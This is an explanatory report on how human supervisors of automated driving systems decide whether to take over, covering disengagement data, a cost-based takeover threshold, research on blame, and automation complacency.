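# Incentives for human supervisors to take over from automated driving systems or let them run

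## What do human supervisors of driving systems do, and what counts as a disengagement?

Human supervisors of automated driving watch a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by computer, and take control when the computer is about to make a mistake. Developers have relied on them for as long as they have tested on public roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, began testing in 2009. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company had by then driven more than 20 million miles, most of them with a trained person in the driver's seat. Owners of ordinary cars with automatic steering now do similar work without pay. All these supervisors must repeatedly choose whether to take over or let the system continue, and their choice is influenced by tiredness, trust, the employer's instructions and fear of blame, as well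 as by the traffic.

### Who counts as the driver

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). The most important boundary for supervision is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the scale, when the features are on you are still driving at Level 2 and below, even with your feet off the pedals, but not at Level 3 and above, even if you are in the driver's seat.

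A driver assistance system, which falls below that boundary, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a licensed driver stays responsible and must watch the road throughout. Systems above the boundary are called automated driving systems. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses this term for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need this person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only under set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or weather.

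Testing complicates this, because the level describes what the developer is trying to build, not how well it works yet. A prototype robotaxi can be Level 4 by design and still have someone watching it every second. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 testing rules, a car is an "autonomous test vehicle" whether or not a person inside monitors it and can take over. But the same rules require the person at the wheel to obey the traffic code whether the system is on or off. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says that if you have to pay attention, you are still driving, a rule of thumb that fits prototypes as well as family cars.

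### The people who supervise

A test driver (the industry also uses "safety driver" and "vehicle operator") sits at the wheel of a developer's car while the automated driving system drives. Waymo's operators, as Schwall and colleagues described them, watch the system and the street and stay ready to take control if a conflict develops. They do no navigating, path planning or steering while the system is on. California requires test drivers to have three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean record, and training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

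Taking over requires little physical effort. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) covers safety drivers at Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely from an operations centre. The safety driver sits in the car and overrides the remote driver by pressing either pedal or moving the steering wheel. This safety driver supervises a human rather than an automated system, but uses ordinary car controls.

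Private drivers have the same wheel and pedals but no employer to train them or send them home when they are tired, so they must judge for themselves whether they are fit to supervise the system. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, several people said they switched off Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's driver assistance system, when they were worn out, because watching it demanded more of them than driving did. One preferred to drive home manually at the end of the day rather than wonder whether the car would slow down in the middle of an intersection.

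At Level 3, the system watches the road instead of the private driver, who must take over when it issues a request. According to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), the driver must notice and interpret the request, look back at the road, choose an action, carry it out and then steady the car. A driver who touches the brake quickly can still manoeuvre poorly afterwards.

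Other supervisors have no steering wheel. A remote assistant works outside the car and, under California's rules, may advise the system, give it a new goal or bring the car to a stop, but may not drive it. Remote driving is a separate job with its own permit. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the same limit at Waymo, whose remote staff could help the system but not control the vehicle. A company may also put a monitor in the passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals, a role that California's definitions don't include.

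The state requires every test driver, remote assistant and remote driver to be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer. So the company that wants a launch date and useful data from each drive also trains and directs the person who decides when its car has failed. Private drivers don't face that pressure, but they have usually paid for the system and lose its convenience whenever they turn it off.

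### Kinds of disengagement

A disengagement is the end of automated control during a drive. The system may disengage because a sensor fails or the software detects a fault, and control then passes back to the person. A disengagement that the person starts is called a takeover. Some drivers take over to avoid immediate danger, such as by braking when the car is heading for a cyclist. Others take over as a precaution, for example because a truck ahead is drifting in its lane and the car has not yet reacted, although nothing has gone wrong and perhaps nothing would have. Many takeovers are routine and happen because the route ends or a planned engineering test calls for manual driving.

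Drivers also disengage out of personal preference. The Tesla users in the interview study switched the system off out of frustration or embarrassment, or because they enjoy driving. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) lists courtesy to other road users among the general reasons for disengaging, alongside urgent situations, driver caution and software errors.

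A takeover that averts harm is easy to distinguish from a precautionary one in theory, but much harder while driving, because the driver has to act before finding out which it was.

Any count of disengagements therefore depends on which kinds it includes. Schwall and colleagues counted every occasion on which automated mode ended. California's former reporting rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only failures of the technology and occasions when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing that rule with reports of system failures described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The wording of the old rule favours the narrower reading, though companies evidently did not all apply it the same way.

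### Who starts them

Khan and colleagues analysed California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 on behalf of a safety centre within the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers started about 89% of the disengagements in the first year and 84% in the second, an average of 86%. An earlier study that they review put the share at 75% for 2014 to 2018, after excluding about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 records. The records were excluded mostly because two companies had entered only "operator takeover" for each disengagement that a person started.

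The 86% includes cases in which drivers acted out of caution, because their instructions were to disengage if they had any doubt, so it is not the share of cases in which a person rescued the car. Khan and colleagues don't give a number for these cautious drivers, writing "some" in their summary and "many" in the body of the study. A number would be hard to get from the reports, because companies largely reused stock phrases. The 8,216 reports filed for 2022 contained only 238 distinct descriptions of what had happened. Apple alone filed 73% of that year's reports and 49% of the next year's, so its instructions to drivers may have shaped the average considerably. Companies also differed in what they reported. Waymo, for example, replayed takeovers in software and left out those where nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

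This kind of replay, called counterfactual simulation, gives a better view of how often a takeover prevents a crash, at least for one fleet. Schwall and colleagues applied it to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators at the wheel. In 29 disengagements, the simulations showed that the car would probably have touched something had the operator done nothing. The rest, more than 99.9% of the total, led to no simulated contact. Those figures imply more than 29,000 disengagements that year, or at least one every 210 miles or so.

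The total includes routine disengagements, so not all 29,000 happened because a driver was worried. A car that would have hit nothing might still have blocked a junction or frightened a cyclist. The simulations also rely on Waymo's own models of how other road users would have reacted, and Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. Even with generous allowance for these limitations, takeovers that prevented a collision were a very small part of what these supervisors did.

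### Two ways to be wrong

A supervisor can err by taking over unnecessarily or by failing to take over when needed. A takeover is unnecessary if the system would have coped by itself. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical case that fits this definition. A car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The operator can see that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over, and brings the car back up to speed. Without the takeover, the car would have slowed considerably and then driven on. The operator has saved a few seconds and spared the driver behind some braking, but the developer now has only a simulation, rather than a record, of how the car would have handled the crosswalk.

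A missed takeover is a failure to act, or to act in time, when the system would not have handled the situation. The situations that Khan and colleagues drew from the 2022 reports include a test car not stopping at an intersection. Suppose a test driver has watched such a car brake late, but successfully, at forty stop signs that week. At the next one it does not brake. The driver waits for the usual late stop, realises a second afterwards that it is not coming, and hits the brake pedal when the car is already in the path of cross traffic. Although the driver took over, this still counts as a missed takeover because it came too late to prevent the harm.

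An unneeded takeover goes into the log, and engineers can replay it. A missed takeover is obvious if it ends in a crash, but if another motorist swerves out of the way, the mile may look uneventful in a count of disengagements.

A rule that supervisors must never take over would show exactly what the system does in every situation, but it would endanger pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part, and it would defeat the purpose of having a test driver. Schwall and colleagues credit cautious disengagements with lowering the risk of collision during early testing. They also report that Waymo stores each disengagement as a scenario and tests later software against it, so a takeover can protect people and still give engineers useful information.

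A policy of always taking over when the street gets complicated fails because the system gains experience only on easy streets. California requires developers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before they try driverless testing (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A fleet could cover that distance without the system ever finishing a difficult left turn, and the developer would then remove the driver knowing little about how the system handles one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, which is that what happens to a car with an operator aboard may differ from what would have happened without one.

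### Supervision in late 2026

Some companies already run cars with nobody in the driver's seat. On December 2, 2026, Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional, a developer owned by Hyundai, was carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas without a driver. A week earlier, Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro had begun driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Nuro had run those cars around the clock since December 2025, always with a safety operator in the driver's seat (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*).

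Regulators can tighten the limits on driverless service. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after Waymo's cars drove into work zones, and that the company paused freeway rides in every market.

Companies with testing permits logged more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). This total covers testing both with and without a driver. It excludes all systems below Level 3 and the miles that private drivers supervise in their own cars, where they have no one's instructions to follow.

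## What does a supervisor weigh before taking over?

A supervisor who sees another car drifting towards the lane line has a second or two to guess whether the system will cope. An unneeded takeover and a missed one are rarely equally bad. A standard way to compare them in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is to multiply the severity of each bad outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the lower total. Nobody does this arithmetic at the wheel, but it shows how far a change in the supervisor's circumstances, such as a new instruction from an employer, ought to shift the decision.

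### The takeover threshold

Let p be the chance of a crash if the system keeps driving, and let L be the loss from a crash, in money or some other unit. The expected loss from leaving the system on is then pL.

A takeover doesn't remove that expected loss entirely, since the person may act too late or badly. If s is the chance that the takeover prevents the crash, an expected loss of p(1 − s)L remains. The takeover may also cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened, and if the chance of that is r, it adds rL. All the other drawbacks of taking over, such as a jolt for the passengers, a spoiled test or an irritated manager, are counted in k. In a self-driving ambulance, k might include turning away from a patient. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) points out that the crew may have to give medical care and supervise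 the driving at the same time.

Taking over is the better choice when its total cost is lower:

p(1 − s)L + rL + k < pL

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves rL + k < psL, and dividing by sL gives the rule:

p > (k + rL) / (sL)

The right-hand side is the takeover threshold, the probability of harm above which the supervisor takes over. The table calculates it for three cases, using invented numbers throughout. In each case, a takeover prevents eight crashes in ten (s = 0.8), and one takeover in 10,000 causes a crash (r = 0.0001).

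| Invented case | L | k | Threshold | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver counts the whole loss from a crash | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The driver counts only the part he or she would bear | 50,000 | 20 | 0.000625 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The same driver also risks a rebuke for each takeover | 50,000 | 500 | 0.0126 | 1 in 79 |

The second driver considers only their own share of the loss from a crash, most of which falls on pedestrians, passengers and insurers. In the third case, the driver also risks a rebuke for taking over early, as some test drivers have reported receiving, and this raises k to 500. The threshold is then about 84 times that in the first case, and the driver would let the system continue through a situation with a 1% chance of ending in a crash.

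The threshold has two parts, r/s and k/(sL), and the distortion comes from the second. The first doesn't contain L and is 0.000125 in every row. A driver who bears only a twentieth of the loss discounts the crashes a takeover would cause as heavily as those it would prevent, so the discount cancels out. The second part grows because this driver bears a twentieth of L but all of k. If the driver bore a twentieth of both, the threshold would return to 0.00015.

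A low threshold also means that nearly all justified takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. If a driver takes over when the chance of a crash is exactly 0.00015, the system would have avoided a crash by itself about 6,666 times out of 6,667, but the driver was still right to act. So the rarity of simulated contacts in Waymo's Phoenix data isn't enough by itself to show that the operators took over too readily.

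*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a similar rule for machines that a person can override. In its model, an override is worthwhile when the advantage of human control is at least the cost of switching divided by the probability that the override goes through. (Multiplying the threshold rule by L gives the equivalent here, which is that pL must exceed (k + rL)/s.) The model adds up costs over many future steps instead of looking at a single moment. But it assumes that the person and the machine share one goal, so it can't represent a driver who fears a rebuke. Banik and Hovakimyan tried it on holding a small drone at a set altitude, and have not yet matched its numbers to real operators.

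### Crashes that takeovers cause

A crash in Mountain View, California, on October 19, 2018, shows that a trained person can make the car less safe, so r should not be set at zero.

According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the California DMV, one of the company's minivans was driving itself along El Camino Real at about 21 mph. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car to the minivan's left began moving into the minivan's lane to get round the truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital with injuries.

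In a blog post, *The very human challenge of safe driving*, Waymo's chief executive described the company's review of the crash. While the driver was concentrating on the car ahead, the system was also tracking the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what both would do. In Waymo's simulation, the system would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody.

Waymo judged its own product with its own software, and the result suited its argument that computers can drive more safely than people. The post mentions no outside check. Still, the takeover clearly put the minivan in the motorcyclist's path. The simulation is needed only to support the claim that no other collision would have happened without the takeover. The crash also shows that one value of r can't cover every kind of takeover. If the driver had braked in lane, the motorcyclist on the right would probably have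 been safer, though a vehicle close behind might not have been.

A similar crash had happened two years earlier. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, 2020) quotes a report from September 2016 in which a car cut in front of a self-driving test car that was finishing a lane change. The test driver took control and merged quickly back to the right, where a vehicle approaching from behind struck the test car.

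It is hard to say how often this happens. Alambeigi and colleagues examined 114 Californian crashes between October 2014 and June 2019 in which the car was driving itself or control was being handed over, and 18 happened during a change from automated to manual control. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counts 145 crashes of supervised cars in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 26 of them, the system had disengaged just before impact.

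Neither share is an estimate of r, which would require knowing how many takeovers ended safely and separating the crashes that drivers caused from those they tried and failed to prevent. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* suggests that the technology was the underlying cause of all 26 and that they could count as automated-mode crashes. This may be fair for most of them, but it would misclassify a crash like the one in Mountain View. The same study notes that there is no crash report when a driver prevents a crash, so these records leave out successful takeovers.

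Even a tiny r matters for a large fleet. If each of Waymo's roughly 29,000 Phoenix disengagements had been a takeover with the hypothetical one-in-10,000 risk, they would have caused about three crashes.

### Acting now or waiting a second

The formula assumes a single decision with a known p. On the road, p changes from second to second, and the supervisor can also wait and see.

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign and p is 0.0002, slightly above the threshold in the first row of the table. (These numbers are invented too.) Taking over immediately has an expected cost of 160, made up of 40 for crashes that the takeover fails to prevent and 120 for rL and k. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 200. The driver could also wait one second to see whether the car is braking, and take over only if it isn't. Waiting cuts s from 0.8 to 0.5, but the expected cost is only about 100, because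 the driver almost never has to take over. Waiting is therefore the best option, even though p is over the threshold. If the delay cut s to below about 0.2, taking over immediately would be better.

The example understates the risk of waiting because it assumes that the driver recognises the failure as soon as it becomes visible, and that a hurried takeover is no more likely to cause a crash than a calm one.

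Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested how people respond when an automated driving system fails without an alert. Participants in a driving simulator supervised a car on a bend. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error that made the car drift towards the edge of the road, sometimes quickly and sometimes almost imperceptibly. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel, and in 2.5% of trials they did so before the error began. When they took over after the error began, they waited longer if the drift was slower, and their timing varied more. Mole and colleagues used these responses to build a statistical model, which predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

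The steering failed in every trial, so participants had much more reason to expect trouble than a driver on an uneventful commute. Mole and colleagues also argue that reaction time by itself is a poor measure of safety. A two-second response leaves ample time if the car needs six seconds to reach the edge of the road, but is too late if it needs one. When a system requests a takeover, its designers can try to leave enough time for one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on such requests, treats the time people need to resume control as the minimum time budget. When a system fails silently, nobody has set a time budget, and the supervisor doesn't know how much time is left.

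*Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses another model of how long drivers wait before taking over, by Kamaraj and Lee. In this model, drivers gather evidence from the difference between how the automated car follows the vehicle ahead and how they would have followed it. The evidence builds up over time, and the driver takes over when it reaches a personal limit. This fits the frustrated Tesla users who switched off the automation when the car was in no danger. It also implies that drivers can miss some dangers, because the evidence measures how much they disagree with the car's driving rather than how risky it is. If the car is about to make the same mistake the driver would have made, the driver has no reason to intervene.

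Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, examined more directly whether people weigh gains against losses. They first had 315 people in China rate outcomes from −10 to 10. In one task, the system advises whether to avoid oncoming traffic. Ratings averaged 5.57 for avoiding it when the system rightly said to, and −3.96 for failing to avoid it. When there was no need to avoid anything, ratings averaged 2.77 for carrying on and 0.25 for avoiding anyway. Someone with exactly these values should take evasive action whenever the chance of danger is above about 21%.

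That is far higher than any threshold in the table, but it is a poor measure of how much risk people accept on the road, because a scale that stops at −10 can't show a crash as thousands of times worse than a delay. The ratings are more useful for comparing choices made with and without time pressure. In a simulator, 54 people with no time limit took 3.5 seconds on average to choose, and their choices came within about 15% of the best score possible under the survey's ratings. Another 54 had to choose under time limits, with a system that was right 90% of the time. They tended to make the cautious choice regardless of its advice, which was too cautious by the survey's ratings. When such a system indicates that there is no need to avoid anything, the chance of danger is 10%, well under 21%.

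Participants made these choices by pressing a key, so a cautious choice could not cause a collision. Like the participants, the test driver in Mountain View had very little time and chose to avoid the obvious danger, but that choice caused a collision.

### Blame for acting and for not acting

A crash can also harm a supervisor through how other people judge and treat them afterwards, which may depend on whether the supervisor acted. The best-known experiments on this question are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, Nature Human Behaviour, 2020).

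Participants in the United States read hypothetical stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a primary driver and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and intervenes if it makes an error. Either can be a human or a machine. In the "bad intervention" story, the car is on a safe course until the secondary driver takes over unnecessarily and swerves into the pedestrian. In the "missed intervention" story, the car is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The analysis combines the two ratings.

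*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings for each kind of car. These are the averages for a car that drives itself under human supervision. "Machine" covers ratings of the car and of the people or company behind it.

| Experiment | Bad intervention: human | Bad intervention: machine | Missed intervention: human | Missed intervention: machine |
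|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 86.9 | 16.2 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Study 2 | 83.1 | 22.1 | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Study 3 (one death or five) | 38.0 | 28.1 | 41.6 | 36.7 |

The published paper concentrates on missed interventions, where both drivers have made a mistake and the human still gets more of the blame. The gap in blame was about 17 points in the first two studies, which pool several kinds of car, and about 11 points in a fourth study, which had 375 participants and used stories made to look like news articles. The human also got more of the blame in the fifth study, which had a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, but the gap was only 2.6 points.

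Part of the gap arises because people are more lenient towards the machine when a human is there to share the blame. In Study 1, a machine driver scored 57 after a missed intervention if its supervisor was human, and 68 if the supervisor was another machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. People aren't lenient towards machines in general. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however hard the situation was.

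People also hold a human less responsible when automation is involved. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants rated a human driver about half a standard deviation less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was switched off. Awad and colleagues found a smaller difference in Study 2, where an ordinary driver who failed to swerve scored 75.7 and a human supervisor scored 70.2.

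For a supervisor deciding whether to take over, the important comparison is between wrongly intervening and failing to intervene. People judged wrongly intervening more harshly, scoring it 14 points higher in Study 1 and 13 points higher in Study 2. This comparison isn't among the published tests, but the confidence intervals are well apart. Most of the difference may have nothing to do with automation. Ordinary drivers without automation scored 84.5 for swerving into a pedestrian and 75.7 for failing to swerve away from one, which suggests that people judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission. People don't always judge the supervisor who acts more harshly, though, because the order reverses in Study 3, where the right choice kills one person and the wrong choice kills five.

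Taken alone, the findings of the first two studies would make a supervisor more inclined to leave the system on, but the threshold formula suggests that the effect is small because takeovers so rarely cause crashes. Suppose a crash caused by a takeover is 1.2 times as bad for the driver as a crash after a missed takeover, which is roughly the ratio of the ratings in Study 1. The threshold in the second row of the earlier table would then rise from 0.000625 to about 0.00065, or 4%.

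The overall level of blame matters more, and it has the opposite effect. If fear of blame doubled the driver's personal loss from any crash to 100,000, the threshold would fall by 40%, to 0.000375. There is good evidence that people blame supervisors heavily for missed takeovers. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five stories in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. Out of 100 points, participants rated the driver's responsibility 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They accepted that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to respond, but this didn't reduce the blame. Blame did not clearly differ between drivers who had been reading the news on the car's screen and those who had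 started daydreaming.

Awad and Levine worry that people could learn to shift blame onto the machine, for instance by not correcting its mistakes. This might work in a car that a human drives and a machine can override. In Study 1, when the machine in such a car made a fatal override, it scored 84 and the human scored 19. The strategy would work poorly for a supervisor, who still scores higher than the machine after doing nothing.

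A court may judge a crash differently from survey participants, who know exactly what would have happened otherwise and answer within minutes, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses. Awad and Levine accept that press coverage and emotional detail would affect reactions to a real crash, but they still expect juries to share the bias they found and to let manufacturers off too lightly.

The law also starts from the driver's duties. For partially automated cars, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a legal assumption that the driver must always be able to control the vehicle, even when the system malfunctions. On that view, a driver who misses a takeover breaches this duty, while one whose takeover goes wrong may have been honestly trying to fulfil it. Two cases fit this pattern, since prosecutors charged the test driver after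 Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, while Waymo's report on the Mountain View crash records no citation. But the victim in Tempe died and the one in Mountain View survived, so the comparison is weak evidence that courts would reverse the order found in the surveys.

Employers can review every takeover, including the thousands that journalists and jurors never hear about. Employers' reactions therefore affect k, which the driver bears at every takeover, as well as L, which the driver bears only after a crash. In the invented example, the risk of a rebuke raised the threshold from 0.000625 to 0.0126. Public blame would have the same effect only if the driver expected a crash caused by a takeover to be 97 times as bad for them as a crash caused by doing nothing.

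## Why do supervisors watch less closely as the system improves?

The threshold rule assumes that the supervisor has an estimate of p, the chance of a crash if the system keeps driving. A supervisor who is reading a message has no current estimate, so even a very low threshold won't prompt them to take over. Supervisors can therefore miss a takeover either because they see the situation and choose to let the car handle it, expecting that it can, or because they don't notice that there is anything to decide.

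Fear of a rebuke mainly affects whether supervisors take over when they see a hazard. A long run of good driving by the system also makes them watch less closely, because it lowers their estimate of the chance that the system will fail and makes watching seem less worthwhile. A camera can make supervisors look at the road, but they may still see a hazard and expect the car to brake. An instruction to take over earlier is meant to prevent that, but it only helps if they are looking.

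### How reliable automation weakens monitoring

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control. Designers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to check that the machine is working and deal with whatever it can't handle. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators also lose the knowledge they need for unusual situations, because they gain it by running the process and seeing the results.

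Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms would have to do the monitoring. In a car, an alarm covers only the failures that the system detects, so it won't sound if the system misclassifies a barricade as open road. The half-hour figure may not apply to driving either, because a city street gives a person much more to look at than a control panel does. But the supervisor is watching for the car's mistakes, and a good system rarely makes any, however busy the street is.

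Rare failures are also harder to recognise when they begin, because at first they look like ordinary driving. In a hypothetical example, a car brakes late, but successfully, at one stop sign in 20 and fails to brake at all at one in 100. When it passes its usual braking point without slowing, it is failing in about one case in six. If an update cuts failures to one stop in 10,000, it is failing in only about one such case in 500. The driver in the last section who feared a rebuke, and whose threshold was 1 in 79, would have braked before the update but would now wait, even if every failure to stop caused a crash.

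People also check less often because the system has worked well for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people over four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

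This is weaker evidence that people pay less attention to better automation than it is often taken to be, because the study compared steady with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was steadily poor. The evidence on competing tasks is clearer. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of later studies, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The result still applies to a test driver who has to log events or answer messages while the car drives. It applies less clearly to one who only watches the road, because the laboratory sessions lasted half an hour and had failures frequent enough to measure, while a driver may go an eight-hour shift without any.

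Checking less can even be sensible, up to a point. Suppose a supervisor has something else to do and looks back at the road every T seconds. Each look costs c in interrupted work, a failure begins in any given second with probability q, and each second's delay in noticing it costs D. Looking costs c/T per second. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so delay costs qDT/2 per second. The total is smallest when

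T = √(2c / (qD))

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best gap between looks becomes ten times longer. The supervisor then takes ten times as long to notice each failure, and so is a worse backup when one happens. The car is still safer overall, because failures are so much rarer that the total harm from late noticing falls to a tenth. A supervisor who counts only a twentieth of D, like the driver in the earlier example, would make the gap about 4.5 times longer again.

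The formula's main weakness is that it treats every second of delay as equally harmful. On the road, a delay of a second or two may do no harm, but one more second may cause a collision. A gap that grows from one second to ten exceeds the time that many hazards allow, and the supervisor then gives almost no protection.

### What the driver expects of the next mile

A test driver who covers 100 miles a day will meet about one needed takeover a day if the car needs one per 100 miles, but only about one every 100 working days if it needs one per 10,000 miles. If needed takeovers occur at random, more than a third of drivers would work those 100 days without meeting any. A company with 100 of these drivers would still record about one a day, so its engineers would see failures far more often than any one driver would.

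A failure five months ago may not keep a driver alert today. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people supervised a simulated Level 3 car over three drives, the last of which included a failure. Their trust fell immediately after the failure and then recovered fully. They monitored the car more when the failure began and less as soon as it ended. They also watched more and took over more often when the simulated drive was riskier, which suggests that people adjust their supervision to the danger they perceive. However, Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so the amount of monitoring in this study doesn't indicate how closely test drivers watch.

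Researchers often recommend "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. In a car, too little trust would lead to unneeded takeovers, and too much to missed ones. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that decision makers often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and react too strongly to errors.

But calibration doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. If the system needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles, a perfectly calibrated driver is correctly 99.99% confident that the next mile won't need one. The employer pays for the driver's attention on the one mile that will, but the driver can't tell in advance which mile that is.

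A driver also can't learn such a low rate from experience alone. After 20 working days and 2,000 miles in which no takeover was needed, the driver can rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates worse than about one per 670 miles. Ruling out anything worse than one per 10,000 miles would take about 30,000 uneventful miles, by which time the developer would probably have changed the software. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that companies can extrapolate a falling disengagement rate to help with planning, but not to support a claim that the car is safe, and that new software or a new environment can change how often it fails. A supervisor who thinks "it has been getting better for months, so it will manage this junction" is extrapolating in much the same way, with less data.

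California's early test reports give some evidence that drivers respond to recent experience. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed reports covering 460,097 automated miles between September 2014 and November 2015, 92% of them Google's. In months when the system gave up control more often per mile, test drivers also took over more often. The correlation was 0.73, or 0.82 with cumulative figures. Dixit and colleagues attribute this mainly to trust, reasoning that drivers who had seen the system fail were quicker to step in.

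That may be part of the explanation, but poor software would also produce the pattern. A system that often detects its own faults probably also makes more mistakes that a driver has to correct, whatever the driver's state of mind. The data also combine two fleets with very different average disengagement rates, about 1.1 per 1,000 miles for Google and about 980 for Mercedes-Benz, and a gap that large can create a strong correlation on its own.

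### How fast people take over

Dixit and colleagues also examined reaction times from the two companies that reported them precisely. After an alert, test drivers at both Google and Mercedes-Benz took about 0.83 seconds on average to take manual control. Reaction times were slightly longer when the company had driven more miles, with correlations of 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Dixit and colleagues see this as a sign of growing trust.

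Both correlations are statistically significant but very small. Squaring them shows that cumulative mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The mileage is also the company's total rather than each driver's, so a new driver in November 2015 counts as more experienced than a veteran did a year earlier.

The average is more useful than the trend because it shows that trained people can respond to an alert in under a second. But timing started with the alert, so the average leaves out failures that the car didn't detect. Mercedes-Benz's drivers also got control back about once a mile, which gave them frequent practice. A driver who supervises a far more reliable car in 2026 may be just as quick, but these figures don't show that.

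Simulator studies of silent failures and hazards examine the problem more directly. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), most drivers acted before they had to when driving manually. With a hands-off driver assistance system, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision.

### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

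Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that people can watch a hazard for several seconds and still hit it. Their three experiments at Volvo Cars involved 106 drivers. The key result comes from 76 of them, who each supervised a car on a test track for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, exposing either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. The supervised car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

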